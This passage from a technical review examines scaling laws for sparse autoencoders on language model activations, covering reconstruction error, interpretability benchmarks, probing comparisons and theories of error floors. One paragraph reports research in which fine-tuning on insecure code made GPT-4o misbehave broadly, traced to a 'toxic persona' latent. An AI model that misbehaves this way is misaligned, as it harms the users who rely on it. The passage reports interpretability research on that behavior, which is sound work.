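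$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer (0 or 1), $z_i$ is latent $i$'s score before TopK, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted score into a probability. The team averaged these losses over all the tasks, and a lower average is better.

On GPT-4, the baseline is a set of probes on single entries of the residual stream. The best of these average a loss of 0.600, only a little better than the 0.693 for a coin flip on a balanced task. SAEs with about 131,000, 1 million and 16 million latents all improved during training and beat this baseline, although they weren't trained on the tasks. In the largest run, latents for the tested concepts started to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

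This result is encouraging because it concerns the latents themselves. But the test keeps only the best latent, so a wider SAE has more chances to score well. The 16-million-latent SAE has 128 times as many candidates as the smallest of the three, and the residual-stream baseline has far fewer than any of them. A comparison with 16 million random directions would have shown how much the number of candidates affects the score.

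Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It also covers mostly common concepts, so we can learn little from it about the rarer ones that a wider SAE is supposed to add.

### Explaining latents by word patterns

An explanation can look convincing because it's too broad. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI example, a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scores well because it covers every case where the unit activates (high recall), although it also covers many where the unit doesn't (low precision). This mistake is more serious in wider SAEs because their latents are more specific.

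Checking the precision of explanations in English was too expensive, so the team used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a cheap method that describes a latent by short sequences of tokens. It works as follows:

1. Take up to 16 passages that activate the latent.
2. Shorten each one from the left for as long as the latent keeps at least half its original activation.
3. Replace the remaining tokens one at a time with padding. Where the latent still activates, put a wildcard in the pattern.
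4. Add padding at the beginning to see whether the pattern depends on its position in the text.
5. Measure recall on up to 16 other passages that activate the latent, and precision on passages that match the pattern.

The explanation of one latent in the preprint has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while that of another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On average, latents were easiest to explain in SAEs with many latents and a small $k$. The SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$ was an exception because its latents are active so often that almost any pattern predicts them.

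To measure how much of GPT-2 small's behavior these explanations account for, the team used the patterns to predict every latent's activation, passed the predictions through the decoder, and measured the model's loss. Larger and sparser SAEs did better. The best result beat a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, but most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained.

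Some of that failure is due to the method, since a latent for irony, say, could be meaningful without having a characteristic sequence of tokens. Wider SAEs may also score better just because they have more latents for particular words and phrases. When the team used a language model to score explanations of 400 random latents per SAE, they found it "hard to read off trends".

The evidence for GPT-4 is only informal. The team found latents that respond to one concept in several languages, and others for technical subjects such as algebraic rings. On GPT-2 small, most latents seemed interpretable even in randomly chosen passages where they were active. This is a stricter check than looking at the strongest activations, which tend to be the clearest. But Gao and colleagues said that many of the random activations, "especially in GPT-4", are not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning they don't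 fit a single concept. They thought better techniques, more latents and more training might fix this. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

### Removing one latent at a time

The last of the four tests measures how a latent affects the model's output. If the model's computations are sparse, removing one real feature should change only a few predictions. The team removed each active latent in turn from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, both at the position where the latent was active and at later ones, for 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, because raising all the scores equally doesn't alter the predictions.

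The effective number of affected tokens is $(L_1/L_2)^2$, where $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' scores and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If four scores change by 1 and the rest stay the same, $L_1$ is 4 and $L_2$ is 2, so the effective number is 4. If one change is much larger than the others, the effective number is closer to 1.

Removing a latent affected an effective 10 to 14 percent of the vocabulary, compared with 60 percent for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Random changes would give about 64 percent. The latents therefore have much narrower effects than residual stream entries, but 10 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens.

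Effects became narrower as the SAEs got wider. They also became narrower as $k$ increased, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$. Word-pattern explanations got worse as $k$ increased, so no single $k$ is best on every test. On GPT-2 small, more latents generally improve results on all the tests.

### Wider dictionaries in SAEBench

Later tests on other models were less favorable to wider SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced eight tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, including TopK. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on activations from two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

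For every design, the share of loss recovered (the same kind of score as OpenAI's 98.2 percent) and the automated interpretability score generally rose with width. To measure automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which new passages activate it.

Tests of whether an SAE separates concepts mostly went the other way. One of them starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it uses gender to tell the professions apart. The researchers remove the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and then test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that this achieves:

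$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the accuracy at telling the professions apart, and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on profession. For most designs, the score fell as the SAEs got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a wide SAE splits a general concept into many narrower latents, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. But most designs still scored worse with width when the researchers varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases, also increased with width.

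Some of the apparent harm from width in these tests could be due to unfinished training. All the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, but by OpenAI's trend for GPT-4, an SAE with 65,000 latents needs about six times as many tokens to converge as one with 4,000. However, the SAEs with 16,000 latents had reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also found the same split between improving and worsening scores in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind with up to 1 million latents.

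The results also vary with the random seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated the tests on one Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds. Nearly all the average scores were within 0.012 of the published ones, but the average for a version of the gender test that removes 500 latents differed by 0.042. That difference was within the variation between seeds, so a small difference between two widths on that test may be due to chance.

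The rise in automated interpretability is also less impressive than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on two copies of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with random weights. The SAEs for the trained copy scored only slightly higher on interpretability. They scored much higher on the known-concept and gender tests, so those tests are more convincing evidence about what a model has learned.

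A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns broad and narrow latents together. It reconstructs activations less accurately than TopK but separates concepts better, and it was the only design whose concept separation generally improved with width. Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show the same mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

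Among SAEs of the same design, wider ones with lower error give better predictions but often separate concepts less well. When designs differ, the SAE with the lower error may well have worse latents. Matryoshka's results suggest that the harm from width comes from the training objective and that large dictionaries can avoid it.

### Simple probes as competition

OpenAI's baseline for known concepts, single entries of the residual stream, is easy to beat. Someone who wants to detect a concept can instead train a probe on the whole activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with such probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs.

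"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard probing methods improves performance. For each of 113 tasks, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. When SAE probes were among the options, they were picked for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding them didn't help with few training examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

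Width hardly mattered between 16,000 and 1 million latents, with narrower SAEs very slightly better on average. SAEs with more active latents per token were clearly better.

In an SAE with 131,000 latents, one latent detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a probe score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A test in English alone, like OpenAI's task for the same phrase, can't show whether a latent represents the concept or only the two English words.

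Gallifant and colleagues (2025) got better results than ordinary probes on safety-related tasks by combining SAE latents from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the ordinary probes in that comparison saw only one token. In their own experiment, combining tokens raised the share of tasks on which SAEs did better from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

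A better defense is that classification may be the wrong test. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a probe trained directly for the task. If so, their result is weak evidence of how many features an SAE has found. They call the study a single data point, not a wholesale critique. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say it's reasonable to keep working on more ambitious SAEs, as long as nobody takes this to mean that current ones are great.

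In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

### Finding what nobody labeled

The best argument for SAEs is that they can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labeled examples of something already chosen. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the latent that best separated human from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a period. However, they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most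 strongly.

OpenAI's later paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a more substantial example. It studies why GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, can start to misbehave generally after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code. The researchers used an SAE to find latents that had become more active after the fine-tuning. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

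That SAE had about 2 million latents, an eighth as many as the GPT-4 SAE. Gao and colleagues had already found a profanity latent in a GPT-2 small SAE with only 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, and the model swore much less when they forced that latent to negative values. So a dictionary can be useful long before it is complete. Neither experiment compared several widths, so they don't show whether a larger SAE would have found a better latent or split the useful one into several.

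## The same curves measured on other models and layers

Outsiders can't refit the GPT-4 curves, but they can train SAEs on other models, or use public ones, and measure how the error falls. In the existing studies, wider SAEs reconstruct better, and most of the studies describe the improvement with a power law. The exponents are harder to compare because the studies differ in what was fitted, whether the fit included a floor, and how long the SAEs were trained.

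### A loss that includes sparsity

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described scaling laws for SAEs in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, two months before OpenAI's paper. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied the numbers of latents and training steps, kept the other settings fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget.

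Lindsey and colleagues' loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, so its exponents aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The penalty may fall at a different rate from the error, in which case the exponent of the sum depends on the penalty's weight. An SAE with any active latents also has a nonzero penalty, so the loss would level off above zero even if reconstruction became perfect. They note that losses with different L1 coefficients aren't comparable even with each other. The loss can also fall through shrinkage alone, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

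Sparsity also varies along such a curve, because an L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of active latents ($L_0$). Anthropic reports cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the penalty by less than 1 percent but cut $L_0$ by 30 percent. Under the GPT-4 law, a cut of that size in $k$ cancels much of the gain from doubling the width. Going from 32,768 to 65,536 latents at $k = 50$ lowers the predicted error from 0.45 to 0.42, and cutting $k$ to 35 then raises it to 0.44.

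Anthropic published the normalized MSE of some individual SAEs from the same update. One SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer model had 131,072 latents, an $L_0$ of 33 and an error of 0.16. The GPT-4 scaling law gives an error of 0.42 for that width and $k = 32$. The two labs may have normalized differently, but a gap this large fits OpenAI's finding that larger subject models are harder to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues expected the details of their trends to vary with the model, the layer and the optimization settings.

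### Exponents that rise with k

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed OpenAI's method most closely in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with the auxiliary loss and normalized the error as OpenAI did, but used text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, instead of the activations for each token. An OpenAI embedding model produced the vectors from the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers.

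For each $k$, they fitted a power law without a floor to SAEs of five widths, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. The table's last column gives the equivalent exponent for GPT-4, calculated by drawing the same kind of power law through the joint law's errors at 3,072 and 12,288 latents.

| $k$ | Astrophysics | Machine learning | GPT-4 law, without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | outside the fit |
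| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

On the machine learning abstracts, the exponent rises every time $k$ doubles, as OpenAI's interaction term predicts. Between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, each doubling adds about 0.02 to the exponent, both for these abstracts and for GPT-4.

The astrophysics exponent drops back at $k = 128$. This could be noise, because the error in that series rose from 0.103 to 0.105 when the width grew from 4,608 to 6,144 latents. The widest SAE has only four times as many latents as the narrowest, and the error falls by 16 percent over the whole series, so one odd measurement can shift the exponent noticeably. The range is also too narrow to show whether the error has a floor.

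OpenAI's $L(N)$ describes SAEs trained to convergence, but these SAEs all trained for about 13,200 steps, whatever their width. If the wider SAEs were further from convergence, the exponents at convergence would be larger. None of the SAEs had dead latents at the end of training, so dead latents can't explain any flattening in the curves.

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted the error against training compute and found exponents from −0.11 to −0.16, compared with about −0.06 for OpenAI's compute law if one ignores its floor. Embeddings of abstracts from a single field are probably much simpler than GPT-4's activations, so the faster drop in error is unsurprising. Their results support the idea that extra latents help more when $k$ is larger, but give little reason to expect the same coefficients elsewhere.

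### What the remaining error consists of

A fitted floor doesn't explain what causes the remaining error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for the causes by splitting the error of public SAEs into parts. To compare widths, they used Gemma Scope SAEs, which are trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs use a JumpReLU activation, which keeps every score above a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies by token.

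The method takes three steps:

1. Calculate the SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$ for a large sample of activation vectors.
2. Use linear regression to find the matrix $M$ that best predicts the error from the activation vector. The prediction $Mx$ is the linear part of the error.
3. Subtract the prediction. The remainder, $e - Mx$, is the nonlinear error.

The toy SAE from the first section shows why this might separate missing latents from other problems. If the SAE had no latents for the third axis, its error would always include the third entry of the shifted vector, and a matrix that copies that entry would predict this part of the error exactly. If it had all six latents but could use only two at a time, it would drop whichever entry was smallest in absolute value, and no single matrix could pick out that entry for every input.

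Engels and colleagues found that linear regression explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It explained less for wider SAEs, as expected if they are missing fewer features. The researchers trained the regressions on 150,000 vectors and tested them on 97,000 others, so the high figures aren't due to overfitting.

At the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, as long as the number of active latents was similar. All of the improvement from widening came from lower linear error. At other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, but this trend is hard to confirm because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs there. Using more active latents reduced the nonlinear error.

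Engels and colleagues then extrapolated the curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents. They drew a horizontal line through the nonlinear error and fitted the total error with a power law plus a floor. The floor came out above the horizontal line, which divides the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | Where it lies on the plot | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
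| Absent features | Above the fitted floor | Shrinks toward zero |
| Linear error | Between the floor and the horizontal line | Remains |
| Nonlinear error | Below the horizontal line | Remains |

The dotted lines in the plot assume that the nonlinear error stays constant at every larger width and that the total error keeps following the same power law. The fitted floor is as uncertain as any other fitted floor. If the true floor is lower, some of what the plot labels as linear error comes from absent features. "Absent features" here means the error that more latents would remove, but latents can remove error without matching any feature, as the lookup table in the first section showed.

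Several experiments suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts differ in kind. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. The nonlinear error still affects the language model's predictions, since restoring either part of the error reduced prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

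They also tested the split on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as the data, added known amounts of noise, and removed some latents. The split recovered the noise levels well, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the data and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. A similar test built from random directions failed, so the method seems to depend on how a model's features are arranged.

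Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces much of the constant nonlinear error, for instance by misjudging how strongly its latents should be active. If so, a better SAE could remove that error without more latents. They kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder's simplicity is probably not the main cause.

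The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the same ones that larger SAEs reconstruct badly, so more width lowers the error fairly evenly across tokens.

### A separate fit for every layer

OpenAI fitted its law to one layer of GPT-4, so the curves might look quite different elsewhere in the same network. Zaher and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2. They used all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, which cover the 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and the 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter one. At each layer, they fitted

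$$\ln L = a + \beta_n \ln n + \beta_k \ln k + \gamma \ln n \ln k$$

This is OpenAI's joint scaling law without the error floor. Most layers share only two SAE widths: about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, and about 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger. The SAEs also differ in the number of active latents, $k$, so the researchers interpolated between them to compare errors at the same $k$.

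The exponent for width varies a lot with depth. At $k = 50$, it starts high near the input, falls in the middle layers, rises to a peak around five sixths of the way through, and falls again in the last layers. OpenAI measured its curve at that depth, so if GPT-4 has a similar profile, the curve describes one of the layers where width helps most.

Zaher and colleagues point out that the exponent at this depth is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18, but their fit has no floor and GPT-4's does. The next table puts the figures on the same basis. The first GPT-4 figure comes from a power law without a floor, drawn through the errors given by the joint law at 16,384 and 131,072 latents.

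| Activations ($k = 50$) | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five sixths of the way through | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2, five sixths of the way through | about 0.15 | not fitted |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.38 to 0.40 |

On either basis, the exponents for Gemma 2 are larger than GPT-4's. With an exponent of 0.18, halving the reducible error takes 46 times as many latents, and with 0.39 it takes about six times as many. OpenAI found that the error falls faster with width in smaller subject models, and Gemma 2 is presumably much smaller than GPT-4. The SAEs also use different activation functions, which OpenAI's comparison showed can change the slope.

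### Geometry and depth as predictors

Zaher and colleagues think the exponent varies because of the shape of the activations. A layer's activation vectors don't fill the whole space, and the researchers treat them as points on a surface within it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it, and its curvature is how much it bends. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for instance, is curved and has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

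They estimated the intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, which tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. For curvature, they fitted a flat patch to each point's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest, then measured how much more of the variance the larger patch missed. On a flat surface, enlarging the patch should make little difference. They also measured how quickly the surface's orientation changes between neighboring points, and how much the intrinsic dimension varies from place to place.

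Curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the exponent across the layers of the smaller model and 93 percent in the larger. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 88 and 81 percent. More curved and higher-dimensional layers had smaller exponents.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because many quantities change smoothly from layer to layer. A flexible curve based only on layer depth fits even better. The researchers therefore divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block's exponents with a model fitted to the other blocks, excluding the layers right next to the predicted block. For this comparison, they calculated the exponents directly from the two shared widths. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

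| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic polynomial | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry predicts the exponent clearly better than depth does on the held-out blocks, but the test puts depth at a disadvantage. A polynomial or spline in depth has to extrapolate to layers it wasn't fitted on, which often produces large errors, while the geometric predictors use measurements from the held-out layers themselves. The result therefore shows that geometry carries useful information about a layer, but not that it causes the exponent.

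Other checks gave mixed results. A formula fitted to curvature in the smaller model predicted the larger model's exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and fitting on the larger model to predict the smaller gave 0.97. But on held-out blocks, geometry predicted nothing beyond what depth already did, and depth predicted nothing beyond geometry. Neighboring layers are also so similar that the 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations. To account for this, the researchers shifted the exponents along the layers relative to the geometry and found that no other alignment fitted as well as the original. The resulting p-values are 0.038 and 0.024, the lowest this test can give with so few layers.

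### Floors at six layers

Only six layers, three in each model, have the three or more usable widths needed to estimate a floor. Zaher and colleagues fitted the full law, which includes a floor, at those layers and compared it with three other formulas. The full law scored best at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

When the smaller model's three layers are fitted without a floor, the exponent falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increases. Adding a floor makes the exponents nearly equal, between 0.38 and 0.40, and the layers then differ mainly in how high the floor is. Curvature therefore seems to predict the exponents of the simpler fit mostly because it predicts the floor, and the researchers' experiment on synthetic surfaces also suggests this. Within each model, layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature had higher floors. This is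 only suggestive, because only three layers were measured in each model, and three layers can easily fall into that order by chance.

Training length is a bigger problem. Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with up to about 16,000 latents, 8 billion for widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for 1 million. If the 16,000-latent SAEs had only just converged at 4 billion tokens, OpenAI's trend for GPT-4 implies that the 1-million-latent SAEs needed about 60 billion, almost four times as many as they were trained on. Even at 128,000 latents, one of the two shared widths in the larger model, the SAEs would have needed about twice their 8 billion tokens.

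Undertraining raises the error of the widest SAEs, which flattens the curve and can look like a floor. A fit without a floor term then underestimates the exponent, while a fit with a floor term can overestimate both the floor and the exponent, because the curve appears to drop quickly and then level off. The large exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 may therefore partly reflect the training schedule.

Some of the Gemma Scope SAEs are clearly off the trend. At the first two layers of the larger model, the SAE with 128,000 latents has a higher error than the one with 16,000 at $k = 50$. Before fitting the floors, Zaher and colleagues removed about 9 percent of the points, mostly from the two largest widths, because the error rose with width or the slope was implausible. These filters are reasonable if undertraining caused the anomalies, but they discard some of the evidence against the law and keep points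 affected by milder undertraining.

The same training schedule affects Engels and colleagues' error decomposition, which used the same family of SAEs. If the widest SAEs had trained longer, the total error would probably have fallen further, and the fitted floor might have been lower. The Gemma 2 results therefore provide some independent evidence that the error curves bend, but not a reliable estimate of the floor.

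Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their exponents and floors describe the SAEs as trained, and that they haven't tested TopK SAEs or other model families. Their reconstruction errors are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the team divides by the squared length of each activation vector instead of by the error of predicting the mean, and leaves out the most extreme 5 percent of tokens at each end.

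### Newer dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers many more SAEs to measure. It describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released them in December 2025 as tools for studying jailbreaks and other behavior relevant to safety. The release also includes transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation vector. A scaling law for transcoders would measure something different, because their error also depends on how hard the component's computation is to imitate.

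Another recent collection, Qwen-Scope, allows a rough comparison with GPT-4 because its SAEs also use TopK. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026), a study of how language models answer medical questions, used one of these SAEs on the open model Qwen3-8B. The SAE has 65,536 latents and $k = 100$, and takes its input from a layer 86 percent of the way through the network, close to the depth OpenAI used. Its reconstruction error is about 34 percent, compared with the 38 percent that OpenAI's scaling law predicts for GPT-4 at the same width and $k$.

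The match may well be a coincidence. It involves a single SAE, the researchers chose the layer for its reconstruction error, and they may not have normalized that error as OpenAI did. The same study lists an error of about 14 percent for Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with only 16,384 latents, which shows how much these figures can differ between collections. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends that comparisons between SAEs record how the researchers centered and normalized the data. Without those details and the sparsity, it's impossible to tell whether the Gemma 3 models' activations are easier to reconstruct or the SAEs just had easier conditions.

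OpenAI's law still appears to be the only published one of its kind for a frontier model. In 2026, Zaher and colleagues wrote that researchers had fitted it only at a single layer of GPT-4. Anthropic studied scaling on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but it trained those SAEs with an L1 penalty, so its results have the same comparison problem as Lindsey and colleagues' exponents. Companies may have unpublished fits for newer models. A useful public test would require training TopK SAEs of many widths to convergence at several layers of an open model, which wouldn't need to be a frontier model.

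## Theory and synthetic data: where a power law and a floor could come from

The error curves for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 flatten as SAEs get wider, and a formula with a floor fits them better than one without. The fits don't explain why. The remaining error could be unstructured noise, or it could come from features missing from the SAE's dictionary.

### Covering every direction

A wide enough lookup table, like the one in the first section, can reconstruct every activation vector with $k = 1$, so in principle there shouldn't be a true floor at any $k$. For each vector, the table needs a latent that points in almost exactly the same direction, and the latent's score supplies the length.

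The catch is how many latents this takes. In two dimensions, the latents can be spaced evenly around a circle. If the nearest latent is at an angle $\theta$ from the vector, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ times the vector's squared length. With 8 latents the average error is 0.050, and with 16 it is 0.013, because halving the angles roughly quarters the squared error. In $d$ dimensions, halving the angles takes about $2^{d-1}$ times as many latents, so the error falls as

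$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.003. A billion times as many latents would remove about 5 percent of the error, and halving the error would take about $10^{115}$ times as many.

On such a curve, an error component that started at 0.200 with 8,192 latents would fall only to 0.199 with 131,072, which nobody could distinguish from a floor. The floor in OpenAI's law may therefore be a very slow power law instead of a hard limit.

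Real activations don't fill every direction evenly, which makes covering them easier. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses the same kind of counting for neural networks in general. On data with intrinsic dimension $m$, the error falls as $n^{-c/m}$, where $c$ is at least 2 for a model that approximates with constant pieces and at least 4 for one that uses linear pieces. Zaher and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 at the Gemma 2 layers where they fitted floors. With $m = 20$ and $c = 2$, the exponent is 0.1, close to the 0.09 fitted to GPT-4's curve at $k = 32$ without a floor. So a lookup table that contained no features could produce a similar power law. The match may be a coincidence, because GPT-4's intrinsic dimension is unknown and such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.

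### Noise and the spectrum of structure

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly as SAEs get wider. At the extreme, some of the activation would be unstructured noise.

To see how the error scales on noise, they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. As the number of latents grew, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations, which also have 768 entries. At those rates, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents for noise and 14 times as many for GPT-2 small.

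Noise is easier to fit with 32 active latents than with one because the SAE can choose among far more combinations. Extending the covering argument to combinations of $k$ latents shows that the exponent for noise can't stay above $2k/(d-k)$ as the SAE grows. For $k = 32$ this limit is 0.087, about twice the exponent the trained SAEs achieved. The argument also suggests why extra latents help more when $k$ is large, since each new latent can then join more combinations.

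A sum of fast and slow power laws bends much like a single power law with a floor. Suppose that at 8,192 latents a structured component contributes 0.200 to the error and falls with an exponent of 0.21, while a noise-like component contributes 0.344 and falls with an exponent of 0.04. Up to 131,072 latents, the total stays within 0.001 of OpenAI's law for $k = 32$. But the total has no floor, and at a trillion latents it falls to 0.17, below the law's supposed minimum of 0.20.

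If the slow component were noise, a high remaining error would be weak evidence of missing features. But the experiment shows only that noise would produce a slow curve, not that GPT-4's activations contain any, and the team wrote that they don't fully understand the floor. A language model computes its activations from the text without adding random numbers, so "noise" here would have to mean information with no sparse structure that an SAE can use. Gurnee found that SAE errors disturb GPT-2's predictions more than random errors of the same size, which suggests that the remaining error contains information the model uses.

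### Dimension and curvature

Activations can also be hard to reconstruct because they lie on a curved surface. In Gemma 2, curvature and intrinsic dimension change together from layer to layer, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in which they could vary the two independently. Each surface consists of the points

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{256}} \sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j)$$

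where $z$ is a list of $m$ random numbers between −1 and 1. The first term places a flat $m$-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and the cosines bend it by an amount that depends on $a$. The intrinsic dimension $m$ ranged from 4 to 16. Thirteen of the surfaces were exactly flat.

They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and between 256 and 4,096 latents on every surface, and used the same stopping rule at every width. The shared rule avoids a weakness of their Gemma results, where the widest SAEs may not have trained long enough.

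The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. On the curved ones, the two properties had different effects:

| Property | Variation explained in the rate of improvement with width | Variation explained in the error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

These percentages leave out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions. An $m$-dimensional surface has $m$ directions along it and up to $m(m+1)/2$ directions in which it can bend at any point. The total is at most 27 for $m = 6$, which 32 active latents can cover, but it can reach 35 for $m = 7$.

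The effect of dimension agrees with the covering argument, and Gaussian noise is the extreme case of a flat surface that fills the whole space. Curvature could also produce a floor, even without noise.

In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that at a fixed $k$, curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many latents, because $k$ latents span a flat subspace and the surface bends away from it. This is true of any one set of $k$ latents, but an SAE can use different sets on different parts of the surface. As the number of latents grows, each set has a smaller and more nearly flat part to cover, so the error of an ideal SAE would still approach zero. In their conclusion, however, they leave open whether the residual persists at infinite width. They also don't treat the error at 4,096 latents as the true floor.

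### Features that compete for latents

A language model has many features, and a latent that helps reconstruct one of them may be unavailable for the others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this competition. They assume that each latent responds to a single feature and writes only within that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are at right angles. The total loss is then a sum over features:

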